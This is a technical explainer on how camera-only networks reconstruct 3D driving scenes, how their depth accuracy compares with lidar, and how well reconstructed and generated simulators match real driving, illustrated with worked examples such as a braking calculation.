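Lidar points cover only a small share of an image's pixels, but DVGT needs a depth label for almost every pixel. Its developers filled the gaps with MoGe-2, a network that estimates depth from a single image. For each image, they projected the lidar points into the picture and found the scale and offset that brought MoGe-2's depths closest to the lidar depths. They then used the adjusted depth map as the label.

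The "ground truth" depths take only two numbers per image from lidar, a scale and an offset, and their detailed shape comes from MoGe-2. If MoGe-2 bends a flat wall slightly, no choice of scale and offset will straighten it, and DVGT learns to predict the bend. The developers discarded images where the adjusted depths disagreed too much with the lidar, where the lidar points were too few or too bunched together, or where MoGe-2 gave no depth for things the lidar had hit, such as a lorry trailer that MoGe-2 classified as sky.

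This process was applied to five public driving datasets: Waymo, nuScenes, OpenScene, DDAD and KITTI. Training took about six days on 64 processors. OpenScene supplied roughly three quarters of the samples, so DVGT learned what streets look like mostly from that dataset.

### One pixel on a parked van

Suppose a car using DVGT approaches a parked van at 36 km/h. The van's rear doors are 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The front camera takes images 1,600 pixels wide and has a focal length of 1,250 pixels, so a point on the doors appears 125 pixels to the right of the image's centre. If the focal length is known, that position gives the point's direction but not its distance. DVGT doesn't receive the focal length, so it has to infer even the direction from the image's appearance.

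DVGT shrinks the image to 518 pixels across, which reduces the focal length to about 405 pixels. The doors, 2 metres wide, now span 27 pixels, or fewer than two patches. Attention within the image can connect those patches to familiar cues, such as the usual size of a van and the place where its tyres meet the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the tyres touch it about 20 pixels below the horizon. If the van were 33 metres away, they would touch it 18 pixels below, so a difference of 2 pixels changes the distance estimate by 3 metres.

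Attention across cameras probably adds little here, because the side cameras point elsewhere and only one camera sees the van's doors. It can supply context, such as the width of the street, but it can't triangulate the van's distance as a stereo pair would.

Attention across time is more useful. DVGT's training images are half a second apart, and in that time the car travels 5 metres. In the previous image, the doors were 35 metres away and appeared 35 pixels from the centre, and now they appear 40.5 pixels from it. For a stationary object, this shift means that the remaining distance is about six times the distance just travelled. To convert that ratio to 30 metres, the network must also correctly estimate that the car moved 5 metres, without data from a wheel sensor.

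The point-map head now places the van 35 metres ahead of where the car was in the first image, and the pose head outputs a forward movement of 5 metres. Software that uses these outputs subtracts the movement from the van's position to get the current distance to the van, 30 metres. An error in either output changes the calculated distance.

The network learns to estimate distances in metres during training. On an earlier drive, a lidar-equipped car passed a similar van. MoGe-2 might have put that van at 27 metres, and fitting its estimates to the lidar points across the image might have given a scale of 1.1 and an offset of 0.3 metres, which corrects the distance to 30 metres. Millions of such corrections shaped the weights that now turn this arrangement of pixels into a distance. A lidar on the approaching car would instead measure the 30 metres by timing the 200 nanoseconds a pulse takes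 to reach this van's doors and return.

### From visible surfaces to occupied space

A point map covers only surfaces visible to a camera, but planning requires information about where the car can go. An occupancy network provides this by dividing the space around the car into small cells, or voxels, and estimating the probability that each one is filled.

Elluswamy (2022), in the *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote*, explained why Tesla had adopted the idea. Depth maps looked good as pictures, but the 3D points made from them became inconsistent at a distance, and straight walls came out wavy. Near the horizon, a few pixels covered a lot of road. Each camera also produced its own depth map. Depth tended to change gradually between the edge of a vehicle and the background, which put points in the empty air between them.

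Tesla's network started from the cells. It extracted features from all eight cameras, and then queries, each tied to a position in space, used attention to collect the relevant features from every image. This produced a coarse 3D grid, which further layers refined. The network ran in under 10 milliseconds on the car's computer. It also estimated how each filled cell was moving, so that the car would not brake for space that a vehicle ahead was about to leave.

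A car using an occupancy network can avoid an object without the network recognising what it is. Elluswamy described a pickup truck that looked like a fence. Tesla's software for moving objects identified it as a truck while it was moving, but no longer counted it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. A separate network for static obstacles might not have covered it either. Tesla addressed this by using one network to detect filled space, regardless of what filled it.

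The network also predicted things that no camera could see, such as a kerb hidden behind a parked car. Such a prediction can be useful and is often right, because kerbs tend to continue. However, the images contain no direct evidence of the hidden kerb, so the prediction depends entirely on what usually lies behind parked cars.

The fixed cells of an occupancy grid limit its detail. Zuo and colleagues put the typical rounding error at around half a metre. *Visual Implicit Geometry Transformer for Autonomous Driving* (Shirokov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, ViGT, that does not output a grid. The network first combines the camera images into a map of features seen from above. A small decoder then takes any 3D point and returns the probability that the point is occupied. Like DVGT, ViGT needs no camera calibration.

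The network's training labels come from lidar. If a pulse travels 30 metres before hitting a van, every point along those 30 metres counts as free, and points within a short distance beyond the surface count as occupied. The network learns to classify sampled points as free or occupied, with extra samples near the surface to make the boundary sharp. This rule can mislabel glass as free space, because a pulse can pass through a window. Shirokov and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that a lidar measurement guarantees the space in front of the echo is free.

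To recover a distance from the field, the software samples points along a line of sight and computes

d = Σ tᵢoᵢ(1 − o₁)(1 − o₂)…(1 − oᵢ₋₁)

where oᵢ is the predicted occupancy at distance tᵢ. This is the rendering sum from the radiance field, with distances in place of colours. It works well when the network is sure where the surface lies. If it gives a 50% chance of a surface at 20 metres and is certain of one at 30, the formula returns 25 metres, where neither possibility puts anything.

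Most of the space around a car is empty, so processing all of it slows a network down unnecessarily. In *S2GO*, Hu and Park (2026) describe a camera-only model from Applied Intuition that builds occupancy from a small set of 3D queries, which it carries forward and updates as the car moves. They report that it runs up to 5.9 times as fast as earlier methods.

### Forecasting where surfaces will be

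DVGT reconstructs moments the cameras have already recorded. *GeoWAM* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Uber AV Labs, trains a network of 1.9 billion parameters to predict point maps for the next few seconds. The network first encodes recent images with DVGT-2, the successor to DVGT. It then creates a blank query for each future moment, camera and image patch, and fills in the queries by attention to the encoded images. The point-map head converts the filled queries into eight future scenes, half a second apart.

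Because the training drives are recordings, MoGe-2 can convert the real future images into target point maps. Once the network can forecast geometry, the developers add a second part that derives the car's own path from the forecast. They prevent the planning loss from changing the forecast geometry, because the network could otherwise distort the scene to make the path easier to predict.

On nuScenes, a dataset the network had not trained on, 87% of the distances forecast one second ahead were within a factor of 1.25 of the reference, falling to 70% at four seconds. The forecasts still helped with planning, raising the score from 31.7 to 36.6 on navhard, a benchmark in which planning errors affect what the car sees next. Forecasting only one second ahead brought no gain. Adding 832 hours of driving data to the geometry training raised the score to 39.6.

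These results are evidence that an explicit 3D scene is useful for driving, as well as for checking a network afterwards. They are weaker evidence that the geometry is accurate, because a planner can benefit from a rough forecast and because the training targets were estimates from one depth model.

### What Tesla has described

Tesla has published no paper on its current network, so Elluswamy's talks are the main source. In October 2025 he listed extra outputs that the end-to-end network can produce on request, including 3D occupancy, traffic signs, road edges and Gaussians. Predicting them can help the network learn to drive, but he said "the only thing that actually matters in the car" is the control action.

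He gave two talks titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* in 2026. In February, he said that the network produces its Gaussians in "hundreds of milliseconds", compared with 30 minutes or more for ordinary splatting, and needs no initial points. Tesla can attach such outputs during training and detach them in the car. In June, he described the output as feed-forward, meaning that the network predicts it in one pass. He gave the example of a car that parks too close to a white car, where engineers can look at the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the geometry.

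The timing suggests that the Gaussians do not guide the steering directly. The car issues a control command 36 times a second, or about every 28 milliseconds. Even if a reconstruction took only 200 milliseconds, it would arrive seven commands late, and at 100 km/h the car would have moved more than 5 metres. The network may well use some internal form of the same geometry, as Elluswamy believes, but a correct-looking set of Gaussians doesn't prove that the steering relied on it.

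How Tesla trains this output also has to be inferred. *pixelSplat* (Charatan, 2024) showed that a network can predict Gaussians in a single pass from just two images, so the general method is public. In 2022 Elluswamy said that Tesla could train its occupancy network by rendering images of the predicted scene and comparing them with camera images held back from the input. If Tesla trains its Gaussians the same way, they are subject to the shape-radiance ambiguity, so stable images from new angles are encouraging but do not establish that the distances are correct. Elluswamy gave no figure for the error in metres in his three talks on the Gaussian output.

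## How accurate camera-built scenes are compared with lidar

Without error figures from Tesla, evidence on accuracy comes from research networks tested on public recordings. At short range, the best of them have an average distance error of 4% to 10%. Lidar's error is a few centimetres. The gap widens with distance, and how much it matters depends on what the car uses the measurement for.

### What the scores measure

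The most common score is absolute relative error. For every pixel with a reference distance D, the tester calculates |D̂ − D|/D, where D̂ is the network's estimate, and averages the results. A network that places everything 10% too far away scores 0.1. For comparison, the 3-centimetre error in Hesai's manual is a relative error of less than 0.001 at 40 metres.

The second score, written δ < 1.25, is the share of pixels for which D̂ and D differ by a factor of less than 1.25. A point 40 metres away counts as correct if its estimated distance is between 32 and 50 metres.

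Neither score distinguishes scattered errors from shared ones. The relative error is 0.1 whether half the points on a wall are 10% too near and half 10% too far, or all of them are 10% too far. The average of the points still locates the wall well in the first case, but in the second the whole wall is in the wrong place.

Two further scores, both in metres, compare whole point clouds. Accuracy is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest reference point, and completeness is the average distance from each reference point to the nearest predicted point. Despite the names, lower is better for both. An invented object worsens accuracy and a missing one worsens completeness, but the penalty can be small because any nearby surface counts as a match. If a network loses a post by merging it into a wall one metre behind, each reference point on the post adds at most about a metre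 to the total before averaging.

### DVGT's two results on nuScenes

DVGT's measured accuracy on the nuScenes dataset depends on the reference used. Zuo and colleagues report a relative error of 0.069 against their dense reference, with 95.3% of points within the threshold. Against actual lidar returns, the error is 0.13 and 86% of points are within the threshold. The proportion of points outside the threshold therefore triples, from about 5% to 14%.

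The paper includes the lidar test to compare DVGT with older models that predict depth maps, and it doesn't analyse the drop. Its method suggests two causes. DVGT learned from the same kind of MoGe-2 depth maps that make up the dense reference, so any systematic error it copied from MoGe-2 lowers its score only in the lidar test. The validation data also excludes images on which MoGe-2 and the lidar disagreed badly, and those images are likely to be harder than average.

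Lidar returns are an imperfect reference too. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026) points out that cameras and lidar capture a scene at slightly different moments, so points from a moving object can land on the wrong pixels. Some of the 0.13 probably comes from this misalignment rather than from the network, but that figure is still the better guide to whether DVGT could replace a lidar.

The scores understate DVGT's lead over its rivals, because DVGT's developers used lidar points to rescale the output of VGGT and several other relative-scale models before scoring it. Even with this help, VGGT's error on nuScenes was 0.243, compared with DVGT's 0.069. Rescaling can make a large difference, as in *ReconDrive* (2026), where VGGT's raw point maps were badly out of scale with nuScenes lidar but came close to it when multiplied by a single factor.

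DVGT did less well on the Waymo dataset. Its relative error was 0.106, with 92.1% of points within the threshold, but its accuracy was 1.71 metres and its completeness 2.22 metres (lower is better for both), compared with 0.46 and 0.49 on nuScenes. Driv3R, an older driving model, reached 0.80 and 1.31 metres on Waymo after rescaling. Zuo and colleagues attribute DVGT's weaker Waymo results to the training mix, which gave Waymo little weight for its size, whereas nuScenes resembles the dataset that supplied most of the training samples. If they are right, a network's accuracy on one carmaker's vehicles is only a limited guide to its accuracy on another's.

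Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. VGGT's relative error on Waymo is 0.176 in the DVGT paper, 0.333 in the paper on DVGT's successor and 0.084 in Shirokov and colleagues' tests of their occupancy network, ViGT. The same team produced the first two figures using the same kind of dense reference, but in the later test it gave VGGT the images one moment at a time. Shirokov's team scored VGGT against lidar returns instead. The spread between these scores is wider than the difference between many competing models.

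### Newer networks and longer distances

DVGT is too slow for a moving car. When the images arrive one moment at a time, it averages 1.88 seconds per update. A car at 30 m/s travels 56 metres in that time. *DVGT-2* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to 0.27 seconds, or 8 metres of travel, by storing the features from the last four moments instead of recalculating them.

The faster network also estimates distance better. Against the same kind of dense reference, its relative error is 0.055 on nuScenes and 0.073 on Waymo, with 96.5% and 94.9% of points within the threshold. Its accuracy score on nuScenes got worse, from 0.47 to 0.78 metres, because it joins successive scenes using its own estimates of how far the car has moved, and errors in those estimates accumulate. This is less important for braking, which depends more on the current distance than on the joined-up map.

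ViGT has a relative error of 0.068 on nuScenes when scored along real lidar beams, about half of DVGT's 0.13, but it covers only 40 metres in each direction. Its error is higher on Waymo (0.121) and ONCE (0.169). *Foundation4D* reports the lowest depth error of the methods it compared on both nuScenes and Waymo, after its developers fine-tuned the network separately for each benchmark. This is a legitimate result, because a carmaker could do the same for its own cameras, but it measures performance on familiar equipment and roads.

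Most of these tests say little about distances above 100 metres. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, put the typical maximum range of the lidar data at 102 metres in nuScenes and 75 metres in Waymo's dataset. They recorded their own dataset, KITScenes, in three German cities with lidars that reach beyond 400 metres, and used it to test existing depth networks that had not trained on it. The relative errors were as follows:

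| Network | Input | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | One image | 0.153 | 0.516 | 0.778 | 0.160 |
| Depth Anything 3 | One image | 0.273 | 0.481 | 0.708 | 0.277 |
| UniDAC | One image | 0.393 | 0.327 | 0.567 | 0.392 |
| FoundationStereo | Stereo pair | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

Among the single-image networks, MapAnything has the best overall score but the worst score beyond 100 metres. The published figures imply that only about 2% of the scored points were more than 100 metres away, so long-range results barely affect the overall scores, which are almost identical to those in the first column.

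All three single-image networks placed distant objects too close. With a shortfall of 78%, an object 250 metres away would appear at about 55 metres, which could make a car brake much earlier than necessary. The stereo network was much more accurate, as two-camera geometry would suggest, but an 18% error at 250 metres is still 45 metres. These networks had not trained on the dataset's cameras, and a network trained on long-range lidar might do considerably better.

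### What a 24% error does to braking

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) approaches a stationary lorry. The car's brakes act after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slow it at 7 m/s². It covers 15 metres during the delay and 30²/(2 × 7) = 64 metres while braking, so it needs 79 metres to stop.

Now suppose that the car waits until the last moment it believes to be safe, and that every distance estimate is 24% too long. When the estimate reads 79 metres, the lorry is 64 metres away. The delay uses up 15 of those, which leaves 49 metres for braking. The speed at impact is

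v = √(30² − 2 × 7 × 49) ≈ 15 m/s

or about 53 km/h. Every one of the estimates would count as correct under δ < 1.25.

An error of 24% is well above DVGT's average, so this example shows what the threshold allows rather than the network's typical error. But smaller errors are dangerous too. If every estimate were 13% too long, the size of DVGT's average error against lidar, the car would hit the lorry at about 11 m/s. At 5.5%, DVGT-2's figure, it would hit at nearly 8 m/s. With a lidar error of 3 centimetres, it would hit at about 0.6 m/s.

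Real cars get new estimates many times a second, so they can correct an early error. The error does no harm if the estimate becomes accurate while the lorry is still at least 79 metres away. After that, any further delay in braking increases the impact speed. The 24% error delays braking by about half a second in total.

Cars also don't normally wait until the last moment to brake. Suppose the car plans to slow at a gentle 4 m/s², aims to stop 5 metres short of the lorry, and keeps recalculating how hard it must brake. Even if its distance estimates stay 24% too long, it brakes harder as it approaches, reaches its limit of 7 m/s² near the end and stops about 2.6 metres from the lorry. The 24% error shrinks from 15 metres when the lorry is 64 metres away to 2.4 metres when it is 10 metres away.

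The danger arises when the car has no such reserve. This can happen if the lorry comes into view late, or the network detects it late, and the true distance is already close to 79 metres. Accurate ranging matters most in this case, and the car has the least time to obtain better estimates.

### From depth to detected objects

A planner also needs to know which points belong to a car or a cyclist, a task on which cameras once trailed lidar by a wide margin. In *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (2019), Yan Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap by estimating depth from stereo images, turning every pixel into a 3D point and giving the resulting cloud to detectors built for lidar. On the KITTI benchmark, this raised detection accuracy for objects within 30 metres from 22%, the previous best for cameras, to 74%. They concluded that the gap had come more from how earlier methods represented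 the data than from poor depth estimates.

Other researchers then applied the idea to single images, but their results were inflated. Andrea Simonelli and colleagues showed in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2021) that the depth networks' training data overlapped with the images used to validate the detectors, so the depth estimates were better on those images than they would have been on new ones. Removing the places that appeared in both sets didn't eliminate the bias, and the methods did not stand out on KITTI's separate test set. This criticism doesn't overturn the 74%, which came from stereo.

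Camera detectors have since caught up with older lidar detectors on nuScenes. StreamPETR, a camera network from 2023, scored 67.6% on the benchmark's combined detection measure, against 65.5% for CenterPoint, a lidar detector from 2021. BEVFusion (2022), which uses both sensors, reached 72.9%. In 2026 *Foundation4D* reported the highest detection accuracy on nuScenes among the methods it compared. But nuScenes is a lenient test of distance, because it scores cars only within 50 metres and the loosest of its four matching rules accepts a detection whose centre is up to 4 metres from the true one.

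Motorway driving needs a much longer range. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) report in *TruckDrive* that a fully loaded lorry at 120 km/h needs more than 150 to 200 metres to stop. When they ran existing driving models on their long-range recordings, performance on 3D perception tasks fell by 31% to 99% beyond 150 metres. These results cover leading models in general and don't measure how much worse cameras are than lidar, but they show that the near-parity on nuScenes can't be assumed to extend to the distances at which a lorry has to start braking.

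### Driving with and without lidar

If small distance errors rarely change what a car should do, a camera-only planner might drive as well as one with lidar. The cleanest test is to train the same network with and without lidar. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this for roadworks, where cones and barriers override the painted lanes. Their network outputs curves for the lane edges, the boundaries of the work zone and a path to follow. An output curve counts as a match if it lies within half a metre of the labelled one on average. The F1 score combines the share of output curves that match with the share of labelled curves that the network found.

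On one real night-time sequence of 773 frames that the team had kept out of training, the camera version scored 0.840 overall and the version with lidar 0.844. The camera version scored 0.509 on work-zone boundaries, compared with 0.549 with lidar. It was slightly better on lanes, and the two tied on the path at 0.990. Because the test covered only one sequence, the difference in work zones is suggestive at best.

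The team also tested both versions in a simulator. Over 211 routes, the camera version had a driving score of 63.0 and 45 collisions, while the lidar version had a score of 64.4 and 47 collisions. But even the camera version used a separate lidar, as did the lidar version, to measure the distance to obstacles in the lane ahead and set the car's speed, up to 8.9 m/s. The result therefore supports using cameras to steer through roadworks, but it doesn't show whether a car could rely on them to stop.

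Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested a similar pair on 483 clips from KITScenes. Over three seconds, the paths predicted by TransFuser, a planner that combines cameras and lidar, differed from the human driver's by 0.95 metres on average, compared with 0.94 metres for its camera-only variant. The predicted paths were free of collisions in 96.5% of clips with lidar and 95.7% without, a difference of about four clips. But assuming that the car would hold its current velocity gave an error of 1.39 metres, smaller than that of every network that did not receive the car's speed and acceleration as a direct input to planning. Because the test rewards planners for continuing as before, it provides little evidence about the value of measuring distance.

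*PRIX* (Wozniak, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a camera-only planner tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rolls each planned path forward for four seconds. The score multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the drivable area by an average of progress, comfort and time to collision. PRIX scored 87.8. DiffusionDrive, which uses lidar and whose trajectory planner PRIX adapts, scored 88.1. A version of DVGT-2 fine-tuned for NAVSIM later reached 90.3 with cameras alone. On this evidence, lidar brings no clear advantage over four seconds of ordinary driving.

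The PRIX paper says lidar remains important for robustness, and it lists bad weather, hidden objects, and failed or misaligned cameras as weaknesses of the PRIX system.

### Averages and rare cases

Because the δ score is an average over pixels, a person has very little effect on it. DVGT scales its images down to 518 pixels across, and at that size an adult 40 metres away might cover 90 of roughly 150,000 pixels. If the network placed all 90 at the wrong distance, the image's score would fall by 0.06 percentage points, so a network could miss every pedestrian at that distance and still score above 95%.

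The average excludes some failures, such as missing a glass wall that gave the lidar no echo. DVGT's published score also excludes the images that its developers discarded, including those in which MoGe-2 mistook a lorry trailer for sky. A camera network trained on MoGe-2's output might make a dangerous mistake on these same images.

The datasets are also too small to capture rare, serious errors reliably. KITScenes contains 339 kilometres of driving. If a network made one dangerous distance error every 100,000 miles, the chance of one occurring in a recording of that length would be about 0.2%. Two systems could therefore score the same on it even if one were ten times as dangerous as the other.

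## The gap between simulated scenes and the road

Because recorded drives contain so few dangerous moments, developers also test their software in simulators. Waymo (2026) reports billions of simulated miles. Those miles are useful evidence only if the software behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between something observed in a simulation and its real counterpart. In practice, the term covers at least three problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

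### Three gaps with one name

The training gap appears when a network trained on synthetic images is used on real ones. Older simulators such as CARLA build scenes from hand-made 3D models, and *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, reports that their artificial look hinders transfer to real cars. Simulators made from recorded drives have narrowed this gap. In *UniSim*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a detector only on simulated versions of 79 recorded drives. On real images, it achieved a mean average precision of 39.9 out of 100, compared with 40.9 for the same detector trained on the real recordings. This measure rewards a detector for finding objects without reporting false ones. When the researchers added simulated views from positions beside the original path, the detector trained only on simulation reached 41.4.

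The reconstruction gap is the reverse of the sim-to-real gap. Engineers train a network on real images, then test it in a scene that software has rebuilt from a recording. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) found that a detector called FCOS3D scored 32.2 on real images and 13.5 on reconstructions of the same views.

The gap between familiar and new roads appears even with real images. Lindström and colleagues also tested a network that maps lane dividers, crossings and road edges from camera images. In the usual division of the nuScenes dataset, many test streets also appear in the training drives, and the network scored 64.5. When the team trained and tested it on separate streets, it scored 26.6. The two test sets contain different scenes, so some of the drop may come from harder streets, but the team attributes the higher score largely to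 the overlap. Testing on a perfect reconstruction of the familiar streets would also have given 64.5, without revealing the drop.

### The same detector on real and rebuilt images

To measure the reconstruction gap, engineers hold back some images from a recorded drive and build the scene from the rest. They then render the held-back views and run the same detector on the real and rendered images. They can compare the detector's accuracy on each set, and check whether it finds the same objects in both and whether the planning software chooses the same path.

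Yang and colleagues, most of them at Waabi, worked with 103 eight-second scenes from San Francisco. Their simulator, UniSim, uses lidar as well as camera images. Lidar points determine which parts of the scene contain surfaces, and the training penalises errors in distance as well as colour. A camera detector trained on real images scored 40.2 on the reconstructions, very close to its 40.9 on real test images.

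The whole driving system matched less closely. Detections on real and simulated images had an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1, and the planned paths had diverged by 6.09 after five seconds, presumably in metres. This was the best result of the three simulators compared, but the divergence is still large given that the detector's average accuracy hardly changed. The planner picks the best of many candidate paths, so a small change in the detections can probably switch it from one manoeuvre to another.

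Lindström and colleagues found much larger gaps using a different simulator, NeuRAD, and 111 scenes from nuScenes, which has lower-resolution cameras and lidar than most large driving datasets. They scored agreement by treating the detections on real images as the correct answers for the reconstructed images, then doing the reverse and averaging the two results.

| Detector | Score on real images | Score on reconstructions | Agreement (out of 100) |
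|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer are almost equally accurate on real images, but PETR loses nearly half its score on the reconstructions and BEVFormer about a quarter. A simulator's fidelity therefore depends on the driving system being tested. A carmaker has to measure the gap with its own network, and again after a major update.

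Most of the lost accuracy came from missed and spurious objects. When a detector found the right object, it estimated the object's size and position about as well as before. The test also left out night scenes and heavy rain, because no reconstruction method could handle lens flare and water spray at the time. Darkness and heavy rain are among the conditions in which people most doubt cameras, so a good average over the remaining scenes would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

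Better rendering is one way to narrow the gap. Lindström and colleagues tried another: training the detectors on some reconstructed images so that the flaws would affect them less. FCOS3D's score rose from 13.5 to 23.5 on reconstructions and fell by one point on real images. PETR's score rose by nine points on reconstructions and fell by 3.5 on real images. This training makes the simulator more useful for testing, but it makes the car's detection slightly worse on the road.

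### Comparing whole drives

These are open-loop tests, in which the car in the recording follows its original path whatever the software proposes. *DecoupleGS* (2026) applies one to UniAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 metres with images from the DecoupleGS simulator, and between 0.94 and 1.15 metres with three other simulators. But similar averages can come from errors in different places, and path error is a poor measure of how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between their path errors on recorded images and how well they drove in a simulator. A score that also counted collisions and progress correlated strongly with driving in the simulator, at 0.90.

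In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the simulated car, which changes the camera images the software receives next. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, runs these tests in scenes reconstructed with Gaussian splatting. The driving network proposes a path, a controller moves the car along it, and the renderer draws the next images from the new position. NVIDIA released AlpaSim with about 900 reconstructed scenes, each 20 seconds long.

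Building such a scene used to take NVIDIA about 75 minutes. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that does it in about 1.5 seconds from camera images and the cameras' known positions. The network needs no lidar when it builds a scene, but it learned depth from lidar in about 40,000 training clips. On the fast reconstructions, 95.5% of the NVIDIA detector's detections were correct (precision) and it found 94.0% of the objects (recall), against 97.0% and 95.5% on the slow ones.

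NVIDIA also ran five driving networks through 140 scenes, six times each, in both kinds of reconstruction, and the networks ranked in the same order in both. This supports replacing the slow scenes with fast ones, but it only compares one simulator with another. The rankings could still agree if, for instance, both kinds of reconstruction made wet roads look too easy.

*Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) proposes testing a simulator by recreating a real drive in it, running the same software release and measuring how far the simulated path diverges from the real one. Urtasun, who heads Waabi, argues that matching overall statistics is not enough. A truck could brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons, such as falsely detected pedestrians in simulated crowds and scraps of tyre on real motorways. The paths diverge if the simulator fails to reproduce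 a false detection that made the real truck brake, and they can also diverge if computing delay or gear changes differ. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) likewise treats the vehicle's response to commands as a separate part of the gap, alongside perception and behaviour.

Waabi's measure is

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

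and the company reports 99.7%. The post does not define what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a 0.3% difference over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, or a little under half a lane. Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator replicates real driving, which is too strong. The post gives no number of tests, and its five examples are all lane changes and merges, with no emergency among them.

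Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give more detail. They paired real drives with reconstructions of the same events, 138 at intersections and 75 on curves, and recorded how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. For both measures, the correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9. They then used the simulator to sharpen an estimate of real performance:

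estimate = F̄ + β(Ḡ′ − Ḡ)

F̄ is the average real result and Ḡ the average simulated result for the same events. Ḡ′ is the average over a larger set of events that the team ran only in simulation, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the real events happened to include unusually heavy traffic, Ḡ will show closer passes than Ḡ′, and the formula adjusts the real average accordingly. With n paired events, k extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

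1 − ρ²k/(k + n)

At intersections, 781 extra simulations cut the variance by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would have required 807 real events instead of 138.

The method needs a simulator whose results correlate with the real ones, but the simulator need not be accurate. If it showed every vehicle 2 metres too far away, Ḡ and Ḡ′ would rise together and the estimate would stay the same. Some of the correlation is probably easy to achieve, because the simulator copies the recorded traffic, which largely determines how close the nearest car is. Luo and colleagues point out that they estimate average performance, whereas safety depends heavily on rare failures. Their result is strong evidence that simulation can make ordinary road testing more efficient, but it provides very little evidence about whether the simulator would reproduce a failure to detect a pedestrian.

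### Leaving the recorded path

A closed-loop test is most informative when the driving software does something that the recorded driver did not, but that is also when the reconstruction is least reliable. The cameras may never have captured the far side of a parked van, so there are no images from which to reconstruct it. Errors in depth also become visible. Suppose a post stands 20 metres away but the reconstruction puts it at 25 metres, in the right direction. It looks correct from the recorded position. If the simulated car moves 2 metres sideways, the post should shift by 125 pixels in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, but in the reconstruction it shifts by only 100.

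UniSim's detector score fell from 40.2 on the original path to 37.0 when Yang and colleagues moved the car 2 metres sideways. Lindström and colleagues trained BEVFormer to tolerate flawed images, but its score still fell from 32.3 to 29.6 after a 1-metre shift and to 26.9 after 2 metres. Two metres is much less than a full lane change. No real images exist from the shifted positions, so part of these drops may come from views that would also be difficult in reality.

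The effects of bad rendering and unfamiliar viewpoints are hard to separate. When Lindström and colleagues rotated the cameras by 30 degrees, the mapping network's score fell from 56.0 to 19.3, though the images did not look noticeably worse. Adding rotated views to the training data raised the score to 43.3, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Much of the drop therefore seems to have come from unfamiliar viewpoints, a problem closer to the new-roads gap than to bad rendering.

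Generative models fill in what the cameras didn't record. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, send the simulated car down a different route or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a test scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture and an elephant on the road. Waymo says Gaussian splats break down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, while its own model remains realistic.

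The model also produces lidar data, but no laser has measured those distances. The network infers what Waymo's lidar would have returned from an elephant, based on videos and on lidar recordings of other things. If real smoke or floodwater scatters laser light in ways the model has not learned, the test will not include that effect. Generated scenes are also difficult to check, because an invented tornado has no real drive to compare with it. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve, a British self-driving company, says early studies of its own generator, GAIA-3, show simulated tests closely mirroring real driving.

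Generated scenes are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the software drives into a generated elephant, engineers can look for the cause and decide whether it would matter on a real road. If the software stops in time, they have learned only that it can handle a generated elephant.

### Lao Siji and what its score leaves out

Reconstructed scenes can also be used for training. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source Level 2 driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at intersections. They left its vision network unchanged and trained about 5% of the system's parameters. In each round, the policy (the part that chooses the car's path) drove through reconstructed scenes, and they saved the situations it got into. Software with access to the map then supplied a path back to the correct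 lane position, and they trained the next policy on those corrections.

The main test used 433 AlpaSim scenes that did not appear in training. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise, the score depended on how far the car got compared with the recorded driver.

| Version | Average score | Scenes scored zero | Front collisions at fault |
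|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 0.377 | 247 | 38 |
| After training on recorded human driving | 0.766 | 91 | 15 |
| After further training in reconstructions | 0.907 | 35 | 15 |
| Final version without its rule for the car ahead | 0.76 | 103 | 76 |

The improvement in steering is impressive, especially since the whole process took about 34 hours on a single graphics processor. But front collisions stayed at 15 after training in the reconstructions. The final version avoids many more of these collisions only because a hand-written rule limits its speed, using the original openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

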